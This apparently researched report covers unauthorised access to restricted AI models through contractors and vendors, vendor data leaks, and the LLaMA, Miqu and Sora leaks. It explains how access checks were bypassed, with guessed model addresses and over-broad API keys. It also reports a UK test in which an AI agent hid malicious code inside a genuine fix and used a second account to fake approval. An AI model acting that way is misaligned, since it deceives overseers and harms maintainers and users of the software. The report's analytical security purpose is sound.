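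The biological classifiers were not running on this route either. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The logs are better evidence than the forum's own description of its behaviour, because they record what people asked. However, Anthropic discussed the incident in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and its rating concerned the risk from those weapons. It had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, and the published summaries of the review don't report a separate finding about those.

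### Whether the two accounts describe one event

The Next Web, Mowshowitz and the security blog that analysed the Risk Report all covered the stolen key. None mentioned Bloomberg's story or reported that Anthropic had linked the two.

| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A handful of forum users, with access through a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
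| Contract work | Evaluating Anthropic's models | Labelling data |
| Way in | Existing permissions and a guess at the model's location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April; still in use when Bloomberg reported on 21 April | About two weeks |
| Other models | Many unreleased ones | Others outside the contractors' assigned work |
| How it ended | No end reported | Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it |

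The timing is the best reason to think Bloomberg and Anthropic describe the same incident. Bloomberg's story appeared exactly 14 days after the announcement, and Anthropic said Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Both accounts also place the access in a vendor's environment. Bloomberg's questions to Anthropic could have been the outside tip.

The two ways in are also compatible, because someone with an API key still has to specify which model they want. A contractor might have obtained the key while others on the forum worked out what to ask for. This is a guess, though. Bloomberg's source described someone using permissions they already had and did not mention a flaw or a stolen key.

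The accounts of how the access ended are harder to reconcile. If Bloomberg had tipped off Anthropic while preparing its story, Anthropic would probably have cut off the group before the story appeared. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. Bloomberg may have been relying on what its source last knew, or the tip may have come from someone else at another time.

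A single incident seems more likely than two groups separately reaching the same restricted model through vendors in the same fortnight. If there was one incident, the description of "a few contractors" may leave out some of the people who used the model. These could include forum members who had never worked for a vendor, whom the vendor's vetting would not have covered. If there were two incidents, Anthropic's August account explains the closure of only one route.

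### Why the restrictions failed

Developers give their models consistent names so that customers' software can find them, and a public model's name is no secret. A predictable name is a security risk only when guessing it is enough to get in. By Bloomberg's account, someone with the contractor's permissions faced no further check once they had found Mythos Preview. Only the secrecy of the model's location kept such a person out, and the format of that location had already leaked.

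According to Anthropic, the key gave the contractors access to models outside their assignments. Someone evaluating a model needs access only to that model, and only until the job ends. A feedback platform usually needs its own credential to pass workers' messages to a model, so a fault in the platform can expose that credential. If this key had worked only for the assigned models, stealing it would have given the contractors a faster way to use models they could already talk to, but no access to Mythos Preview.

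It is unclear why a vendor's platform had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have wanted feedback on the model from a few approved workers, or the key may have worked for everything on the same system. Either way, more people could have reached the model than the list of Glasswing partners suggested. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. In both accounts, however, the access came through Anthropic's own suppliers.

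Anthropic then took two weeks to notice the access. Containing it took 90 minutes, less than half a percent of the time that Mythos Preview was exposed, so responding twice as fast would barely have shortened the exposure. Without the tip, the access might have continued for much longer, since neither account mentions any internal alarm.

This kind of use is hard to detect when the tasks are harmless, as the group's were. Software that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag a request for a simple website. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to check whether its members were authorised to use the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, attackers have used compromised accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. But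 those attackers' requests formed a harmful pattern that Anthropic could find.

In a risk assessment dated 7 April, the day of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks with a model of this ability, but it warned that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". The errors may not have included the flaw in the vendors' platform. If Bloomberg's source was right about the date, people without permission were using the model on 7 April.

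### What the outsiders gained

The outsiders gained access to a restricted model for a limited time through the vendors' environment, which is separate from the service that Anthropic's customers use. According to Anthropic, nobody took the weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

The outsiders did not have the weights, so they could not keep using the model after Anthropic closed the route. Anthropic protects the weights with separate measures, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve access.

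The outsiders could keep any answers they had received. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that anyone had used the key for biological weapons and was much more concerned about distillation. The security blog gives Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack: the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them makes another model measurably better at high-risk tasks in coding, cyberattacks or biology. Reaching that number in two weeks would take

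10,000 / 14 ≈ 714 transcripts per day,

or about one every two minutes, day and night. A few people typing requests for websites would fall far short. The number of requests in the logs would therefore be a good first check on whether distillation was possible, but the published summaries of Anthropic's review don't include it.

The overview of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, does not link the contractors to the one distillation case that involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model. This does not clear them, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or novel rather than listing every misuse it had found.

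### How serious the incident was

Several security specialists saw the incident as a familiar supply-chain failure, in which a supplier lets in someone the company would have kept out. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) emphasised that the group had used well-known techniques and that vendors and contractors are a persistent risk. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He thought Anthropic's controlled release had failed before the model's abilities became relevant. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck thought the publicity had made matters worse, because calling a model too dangerous to release effectively challenges people to get hold of it.

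If they are right, the remedies are familiar too. Companies have long known how to restrict a credential to one task or check permissions for each resource, and neither requires understanding how a language model works.

Lindner argued that if a random group on Discord could get the model, China already had it. A government does have more money and patience than a group of hobbyists, and Anthropic later conceded that a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. This shows that a government could have used such a route, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had. The outsiders' success also depended on having a contractor's access and knowing the format from the Mercor breach.

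Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's reputation was marketing. That same week, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called Anthropic's promotion of it "fear-based marketing". But the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and Firefox were real, and later tests of Mythos 5 make the danger harder to dismiss. In July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

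Mythos 5 is a later model, and the contractors may not have worked under similar conditions. The accounts of the incident show that the biological classifiers were off, but not whether any safeguards against cyberattacks were running, which would greatly affect how much harm the outsiders could have done. Lindner expected AI to be especially useful to attackers with some technical background who lack the skill or time to finish a difficult job alone. People who search the internet for unreleased models may well fit that description.

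The advantage of having Mythos Preview would have faded as other models caught up. According to the security blog, equally capable models, such as the Chinese model GLM 5.3, were freely available by August. But Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start of a few months, so even two weeks of access could have helped an attacker. A single vulnerability in widely used software can expose many organisations that have no connection with Anthropic or its vendors.

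The specialists were right that the cause was an ordinary failure, but it put much more at risk than the same mistake would have with a less capable model. The known harm was small, apparently because the people who got in mostly wanted to try out a new model. Anthropic's restrictions had not limited them to building websites, and someone with worse intentions could have used the same access.

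## Leaks from the companies that hire feedback workers

The forum group that found Claude Mythos Preview already knew the format of Anthropic's model addresses from the breach at Mercor. Vendors hold a lot of information like this, and it can leak even if no outsider ever uses a model. Three such leaks have become public since June 2025: Scale AI left clients' documents open to strangers, hackers broke into Mercor, and a journalist obtained the instructions for a project at OpenAI.

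None of the three leaks is known to have included a model's weights. The OpenAI material concerned ChatGPT, a released product, and some of the Scale AI material concerned a chatbot that the public could already use. It is unclear whether the Mercor files included anything written by an unreleased model.

### What a vendor holds

Clients give a vendor "unreleased model outputs, safety data, eval rubrics, and roadmaps", according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, an analysis by Sacra, which researches companies for investors. The vendor also keeps records of the people it hires.

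| Material | What a rival could learn | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | What the developer thinks is wrong with its model and how it wants the model to behave | Submit harmful feedback that appears to follow the rules |
| Scoring rubrics | How the developer defines a good answer | Write bad answers that still score well |
| Expert questions and answers | The content of expensive training data, ready to use | Alter the examples, given permission to edit them |
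| Model outputs | How good an unreleased model is | Look for dangerous requests that the model doesn't refuse |
| Project names and schedules | Which abilities the developer is working on, and when it wants them | Guess the names of hidden systems, or write convincing fake messages to staff |
| Workers' identity documents | Whom to hire or pay for information | Impersonate, defraud or blackmail the workers |

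Rubrics are probably the most useful of these to a rival. A rubric for a question about an employment contract might give three points for noticing an unenforceable clause and two for citing the right law, and take away four for inventing a court case. An expert's written answer shows only one good response, but a rubric can grade any number of responses from any model. A developer can have software apply the rubric and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so someone who copies it can use it to train a different model.

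Vendors may also hold the secrets of companies outside the AI industry. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files from their past jobs, including spreadsheets, presentations and code, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI told them to remove personal and confidential details first and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help, but each contractor still had to recognise what a former employer would consider confidential.

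### Scale AI's open documents, June 2025

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been keeping confidential project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed 85 documents, totaling thousands of pages, about work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The Google material included at least seven instruction manuals marked confidential, which explained what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how workers should correct these problems. Other documents showed that Google had used ChatGPT to help improve Bard. For xAI, Scale was running "Project Xylophone", which used 700 prompts to make a model better at conversation on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. Meta's documents linked to recordings of good and bad speech, which could let a competitor infer how expressive Meta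 wanted its products to sound.

Scale had exposed its own workers too. Some spreadsheets listed their private email addresses, and others named people whom Scale suspected of cheating.

Strangers could edit some of the files as well as read them (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). This is arguably worse than the loss of secrecy, because someone who changed a line in the instructions could have made hundreds of honest workers give the wrong feedback while appearing to do their jobs properly. There is no sign that anyone did this.

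Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. It did this quickly, which suggests that the fault was easy to fix. Contractors told Business Insider that sharing documents through public links was "incredibly janky", but it is convenient for a vendor with thousands of short-term workers, because the vendor doesn't have to grant each person access when they start and withdraw it when they leave.

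Scale's largest clients were already leaving for a different reason, Meta's purchase of 49% of the company for $14.3 billion earlier that month. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra, or about 13% of Scale's estimated annual revenue at the end of 2024. It pulled back after the investment, and OpenAI also reduced its work with Scale.

Google had reason to leave even without evidence that Meta had read its files, because a client can't easily check who inside a vendor opens a document and has even less control over what people remember when they move to the vendor's new part-owner. Changing suppliers in the middle of training is expensive, so Google's departure roughly indicates how much developers value this information. It may overstate that value, because Google could also have disliked paying a company whose profits would go partly to Meta.

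### The Mercor breach, spring 2026

Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of it, which ran the attackers' code on the computers of any company that installed them. LiteLLM often runs alongside the API keys for AI services, so malicious code inside it is well placed to steal them.

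This kind of attack is hard for a developer to guard against. OpenAI or Anthropic could have vetted Mercor carefully before hiring it without checking every library in its software. The attack affected thousands of firms, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents. Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of them. It was the first organisation to say publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had compromised it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks.

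Another group, Lapsus$, said it had Mercor's data, and it isn't clear how the two groups were connected. The Record, a security news site, reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while the SANS Internet Storm Center, citing TechCrunch, put the claim at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code.

Mercor did not confirm either figure. It said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and hired outside forensics experts. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, did not immediately answer The Record's questions about what Lapsus$ claimed to have. Much less has been confirmed than the headlines suggested. Hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, and Fortune reported that the breach "may have exposed" sensitive data about the company and its users.

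The size of a leak, even one as large as four terabytes, is a poor guide to the damage. Video files are large, so a vendor that films interviews or records workers' screens could lose terabytes without losing anything useful to a competitor. All the instructions and rubrics for a large project might fit in a few megabytes.

Mercor's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed by late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on American press reports about Mercor's finances. The other three were still customers that month, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

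Mercor kept growing after losing Meta. By July it claimed $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. In November, investors put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, EconoTimes reported in *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). The valuation was twice what it had been before the breach.

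The clients who stayed may have had good reasons, since leaving a vendor doesn't bring back stolen files and the next vendor may use the same libraries. But if a vendor can suffer a breach like this and double in value within eight months, its competitors have little commercial reason to spend more on security. Lawsuits might give them more reason to. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says people have filed class actions over the breach, though no outcome is known.

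### What rivals could have learned from the Mercor files

There is little public evidence that the breach gave the leading developers' training methods to their competitors, although some commentary treated it as if it had. Fortune said reports that the hackers had obtained clients' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. The OECD's entry mentions risks to national security, but its summary does not identify a government or company that received anything.

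The forum group's knowledge of Anthropic's address format is the best evidence that the files held technical details about a client. This evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns where Anthropic kept its models rather than how it trained them.

It is also unclear who has the files now. Lapsus$ is an extortion group, so it might sell what it steals to anyone. No developer is known to have bought the Mercor data or trained on it, but this is only mildly reassuring because a model trained with stolen rubrics would probably look much like one trained with rubrics its developer had written or bought.

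#### The legal market in similar data

A competitor may not need stolen files, because American vendors sell similar material. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to Forbes reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The estimate is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

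The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, to work for Chinese developers, though it said the evidence varied by vendor. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments for software engineering, which are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and feedback on its performance. The research firm SemiAnalysis believed that Surge AI's environments had played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

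Mercor has published some evidence of what such data is worth. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells this kind of data, so it had an incentive to publish a good result. But if the result is even roughly right, fewer than two thousand well-made tasks can noticeably improve an already capable model, and a thief could copy that many in moments. Mercor does not mention a sale to Alibaba in the guide where it reported the result.

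In December 2026 the founders of Scale AI and of Micro1, another vendor, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's Russian article *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("Billionaires of the AI market fall out over Mercor"). Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

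If Mercor's annual revenue is $2 billion, 1% would be $20 million, or 4% of the $500 million that Forbes reported, which would make Mercor a fairly small part of the trade. Both sides of the dispute have money at stake, and nobody outside Mercor has confirmed its figure. The share may also grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking clients, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

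The dispute depends on where the data came from. A vendor that writes a set of coding tasks at its own expense can sell it to ten customers without leaking any customer's secrets, and Forbes described standardised datasets of this kind. ChinaTalk said that vendors may also adapt or reuse environments. If a vendor developed an environment for OpenAI and then sold a lightly altered copy to Alibaba, Alibaba would get some of OpenAI's ideas about what to train on. An outsider couldn't easily tell from the finished product whether it was adapted from a client's work. Even a scrupulous vendor learns from one client which kinds of task work well, and its staff can't forget this when the next client asks for advice.

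#### How quickly the information goes out of date

A developer can make some stolen information useless within hours by changing a password or moving a model to a new address. The Mythos Preview case suggests that developers don't always do so.

Comparisons between a model's answers go out of date in weeks or months, which is why Anthropic kept collecting new ones in 2022. They would be even less useful to a rival, whose own model would have different faults.

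Instructions for correcting a fault are useful to a rival only while its own model has the same fault. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini more than a year before Business Insider found the manuals, so by then they were probably of little use to competitors. They would have been much more useful in 2023, and strangers may have been able to open them for part of that year.

Expert tasks and rubrics stay useful longer. A difficult question about tax law remains good training material for any model that can't yet answer it, even after the company that paid for the question no longer needs it. Theft of this material therefore helps lagging developers more than leading ones. It could save a lagging developer the months and millions of dollars it takes to hire specialists, but the developer would still need a strong base model and enough computing power to train it.

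If the hackers did take clients' project files, the most likely result is that a weaker competitor could catch up somewhat faster in particular fields. That would be a real loss for the developers, but a much smaller one than losing the secret of building a leading model. The workers may be affected for longer than the developers, because a passport can be valid for ten years and people can't change their face or date of birth after a leak.

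### Many developers, few vendors

Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which $559 million (about 91%) came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, according to 茄子. Its clients included large developers and newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Business Insider found the secrets of three competitors in one vendor's documents.

Sharing a vendor changes how losses are distributed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and that four developers each use a different one. The chance that all four lose data in the same year is

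0.05⁴ = 0.00000625,

or one in 160,000, provided that the breaches are independent. If the four share a single vendor, the chance is one in 20. The average number of developers affected per year is 0.2 either way. On these assumptions, sharing a vendor makes losses rarer but much larger when they come.

In practice, the average is likely to rise as well, because hackers choose their targets. A single break-in at a vendor with files from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could expose all four companies, so that vendor will attract more attackers, and more skilled ones, than a vendor with one small client, which may not be worth attacking.

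The files are also more useful to a competitor when they come from several developers. One developer's rubrics show what that company tried, but the attempt may have been a mistake. If four companies are all paying for the same unusual kind of task, a competitor can be fairly confident that it works. The competitor can also see which company is spending the most on fields such as biology or finance.

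A vendor's size evidently doesn't guarantee good security, even though a large vendor can afford a good security team and its clients have the power to insist on one. Scale AI had an estimated $1.5 billion in annual revenue when it was leaving manuals open to the public. Spreading the work among many small vendors can also increase the risk. If a developer gives the same confidential material to five vendors, each with a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 23%. Dividing the work helps only if each vendor gets a different and smaller part of the material.

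Mercor expects developers of general-purpose models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies. This would make Mercor less dependent on the developers without reducing their reliance on it. A breach would then expose the banks' material too.

Security testing is similarly concentrated. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that incidents at those three companies had involved one outside firm. The incidents arose from evaluations of the models' security, not from feedback work, but they also show how one supplier's weaknesses can expose several competitors.

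### Project Lily, September 2026

OpenAI's instructions for reviewing ChatGPT conversations became public without a break-in or an open link. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) included details from instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real users' prompts, and quoted someone who worked with the prompts. Cox's other report, on workers dismissed for using AI, also drew on an internal document.

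The project's contractors read a real user's prompt, which may include the whole conversation, and summarise what they think the user wanted. Then they rate and criticise several answers that ChatGPT has generated. According to one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors are also training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

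A competitor would have gained little from this leak, because anyone can use ChatGPT and see how it writes, and OpenAI's wish to reduce flattery was already known. The leak matters more because it shows how much an ordinary reviewer can see. Hundreds of people needed these guides to do their work, and any of them could have described the guides to a rival as easily as to a reporter. On a project involving an unreleased model, the same people could have described its capabilities.

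The leak was much more valuable to the public. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT, and Cox's source doubted they imagined a contractor might be reading their conversations. Some prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents private. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests, which can include where the user lives.

OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a filter designed to remove personal information before reviewers see them, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some. The guides tell reviewers to escalate any personal information that gets through.

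The source who let a journalist see real prompts also exposed users' private conversations to another stranger. Cox limited the harm by not quoting any of the prompts, though he said he did this to protect his sources. The guides and a description of the dashboard would have supported most of the story, but the prompts were the best proof that personal details were reaching reviewers.

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods secret, and a weaker one in keeping customers from learning who reads their messages. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything a worker sees protects both interests equally. Users probably would not have learned about the memory summaries if everyone on Project Lily had kept quiet.

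In the same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. ChatGPT lets users stop OpenAI from training on their conversations, but it isn't clear that users who allow training have also agreed to let contractors read those conversations.

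## Early testers who passed on what they were given: LLaMA, Miqu and Sora

The contractor who described Project Lily gave a journalist documents and prompts. In three earlier cases, testers invited by a developer, rather than paid raters, passed on the model itself or access to it. In March 2023, someone who had obtained Meta's LLaMA models through a programme for approved researchers put them on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, an employee of a company that was trying out models from the French developer Mistral leaked one that became known as Miqu. In November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, let the public use it for three hours.

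The Sora artists' access was most like a feedback worker's, because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. Meta and Mistral handed over model weights, which feedback work doesn't require. The leaks that followed show what could happen if a worker, or someone who broke into a vendor, got a copy of the weights.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to people who applied. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case whether to grant access to academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta had finished pretraining the models, but they were base models, without the later training that involves feedback workers and teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

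By 3 March, a user called "llamanon" had posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent share pieces of it with each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then submitted the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, as a suggestion for saving bandwidth. A machine learning engineer who had both versions told The Verge that the leaked files matched Meta's (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

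Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaked files included a code identifying the person to whom Meta had sent them. While waiting for the torrent to finish, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found that one of the files was the personal download link Meta had given the leaker, and that it still worked. After Presser announced this, anyone could briefly download LLaMA directly from Meta, much faster than from the torrent.

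Meta turned off the link within two hours. Presser then copied the weights to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and had the new copy online 90 minutes later. He assumed thousands of people used it.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its way of releasing models still balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. Meta also sent copyright notices to websites. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the staff member osanseviero posted one, in *Legal issue(s)*, about a page that used LLaMA, and on 20 March Meta complained to GitHub about Presser's download script. The torrent still worked several days after the leak, and Meta had taken no visible action against the leaker,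 whom it could probably have identified.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from sharing LLaMA's weights. They also reported that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused to (Hawley, 2023).

The senators reasonably called the leak predictable, since the programme sent the file to many strangers and it took only one of them to leak it. But their letter also shows how little harm people could point to three months later. The only misuse of LLaMA itself that it cited was by people automating their Tinder conversations. The senators expected spam and fraud, which would be hard to trace to a particular model.

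Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and the academics they share models with. When companies restrict access after a leak, the restrictions also affect people who honored their agreements.

### What people built on LLaMA

A Google employee listed what followed in an internal memo. That memo also leaked, and SemiAnalysis published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

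| Date in 2023 | Development | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, though too slowly to be practical | None given |
| 13 March | Stanford releases Alpaca, a version that follows instructions | Under $600 |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a usable speed on a MacBook | None given |
| 19 March | Several universities release Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | $300 |
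| 3 April | Berkeley releases Koala, which users like at least as much as ChatGPT in over half of comparisons | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant releases a model trained with RLHF, and the data for repeating the process | None given |

The memo's author wanted Google to embrace open models, so had reason to make the list impressive. SemiAnalysis disagreed with the argument, and even the author called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect". The dates are still striking. On 6 March, Presser had predicted that somebody would apply RLHF to LLaMA within two years, and somebody did 40 days later.

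Stanford CRFM (2023) gave the clearest account of how cheap the work was. Its researchers had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 instructions with good responses, which cost less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on these examples to produce Alpaca, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of the OpenAI model without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, and was run by people with an interest in the result. Alpaca still made factual mistakes, such as giving the wrong capital for Tanzania.

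Stanford's researchers probably could have built Alpaca without the leak, since Stanford was the kind of institution Meta approved, and they thanked Meta for releasing the models. The leak mattered more for people Meta would never have approved, or who would not have bothered to apply.

Many of them used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction. Suppose one layer of a model is a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary training can change all of them. LoRA instead learns a tall, narrow table B and a short, wide table A, and uses

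W′ = W + BA.

If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, 256 times fewer than W, so the correction takes little computation to train and is quick to send. People could also share it without sharing Meta's weights, which the memo's author thought put it outside Meta's licence. Even a campaign that removed every online copy of LLaMA might have left these corrections online, and anyone who had kept the original weights could have used them.

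### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people suspected that the model came from Mistral because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

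Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at four bits. Some detail is permanently lost. If the compressed format can store 0.10 and 0.15 but nothing in between, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, and converting the file back to 16 bits only stores 0.15 in a longer form. But the longer form is easier to train, and commenters in the thread *Might consider attribution* on Miqu's Hugging Face page said that people had already made such conversions several times.

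Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the files as a quantised and watermarked copy of "an old model". Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few customers. Mensch said pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released an earlier public model, Mistral 7B, and that the company had made good progress since.

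Mistral had finished pretraining Miqu and supplied it to customers, so it was not a snapshot from the middle of a training run. Its prompt format suggests that Mistral had also trained it to follow instructions. It was intermediate only in that Mistral had built it as a stopgap and moved on to better models. It is still the closest well-documented case to a leak of a partially trained model.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the old model matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had made freely available, in most early tests by users. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral had not released, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, but they suggest that a model its developer considers out of date can still match or beat the best models anyone can download.

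Mensch left a joking comment on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He did not publicly demand that the site remove the files. Joking about the leak did Mistral little harm, since people had already copied the files and the company was working on a better model. It might have responded differently if the customer's employee had leaked its newest model.

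Mistral may have used the watermark to identify the customer responsible, although Mensch didn't say how he knew who it was. He said the leaked copy was both compressed and watermarked, which suggests that the leaker hadn't compressed it to remove the watermark, a possibility one commenter raised.

### Sora, November 2024

OpenAI had invited about 300 artists to try Sora before its release. On 26 November 2024, some of them opened a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description and get a video. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, citing the Washington Post, put the number involved at around 20.

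In their open letter *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected to testing a rich company's product for free. OpenAI had described them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but they felt that it mainly wanted publicity. A few would have their films screened, and OpenAI had to approve every video before anyone could share it. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and artists had no obligation to give feedback. It did expect them not to share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), but this evidently did not stop the protest.

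The artists shared access to Sora through a web page, but never had the model's weights. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI Sora leaked in protest of art washing*, the page used testers' authentication tokens, which work much like API keys. It passed each visitor's description to OpenAI as if it came from an approved tester, then displayed the result. One user suggested that others copy the page, but had tried this without success. The tokens were probably stored where visitors couldn't copy them.

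After three hours OpenAI suspended access for all the early testers, and the page stopped working. By then visitors had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), and there were long queues. OpenAI described Sora as a research preview, so the artists were using an unreleased model, but the company did not disclose how much more training it planned.

OpenAI also cut off roughly 280 artists who had not taken part in the protest. If it could tell whose tokens the page was using, it could have cancelled only those. Suspending everyone was safer while it investigated, because other testers might have sympathised with the protest and supplied their own tokens.

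### Closing access and recalling a copy

As with Mythos Preview, people lost the use of Sora once the server stopped answering, and kept only the couple of hundred short videos they had already made. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, called this "much less devastating" than a leak of the weights and code would have been. (The videos were far too few for distillation to be a concern.)

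Meta faced both situations in one night with LLaMA. At first, Meta could stop people from downloading it through the leaker's link by turning the link off. Once Presser had made his copy, Meta had to ask other companies for help, and no company controlled the torrent.

Takedown requests work badly against copies because they have to succeed every time. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and Meta has a 99% chance of getting each one deleted. If these chances are independent, the probability that no copy survives is

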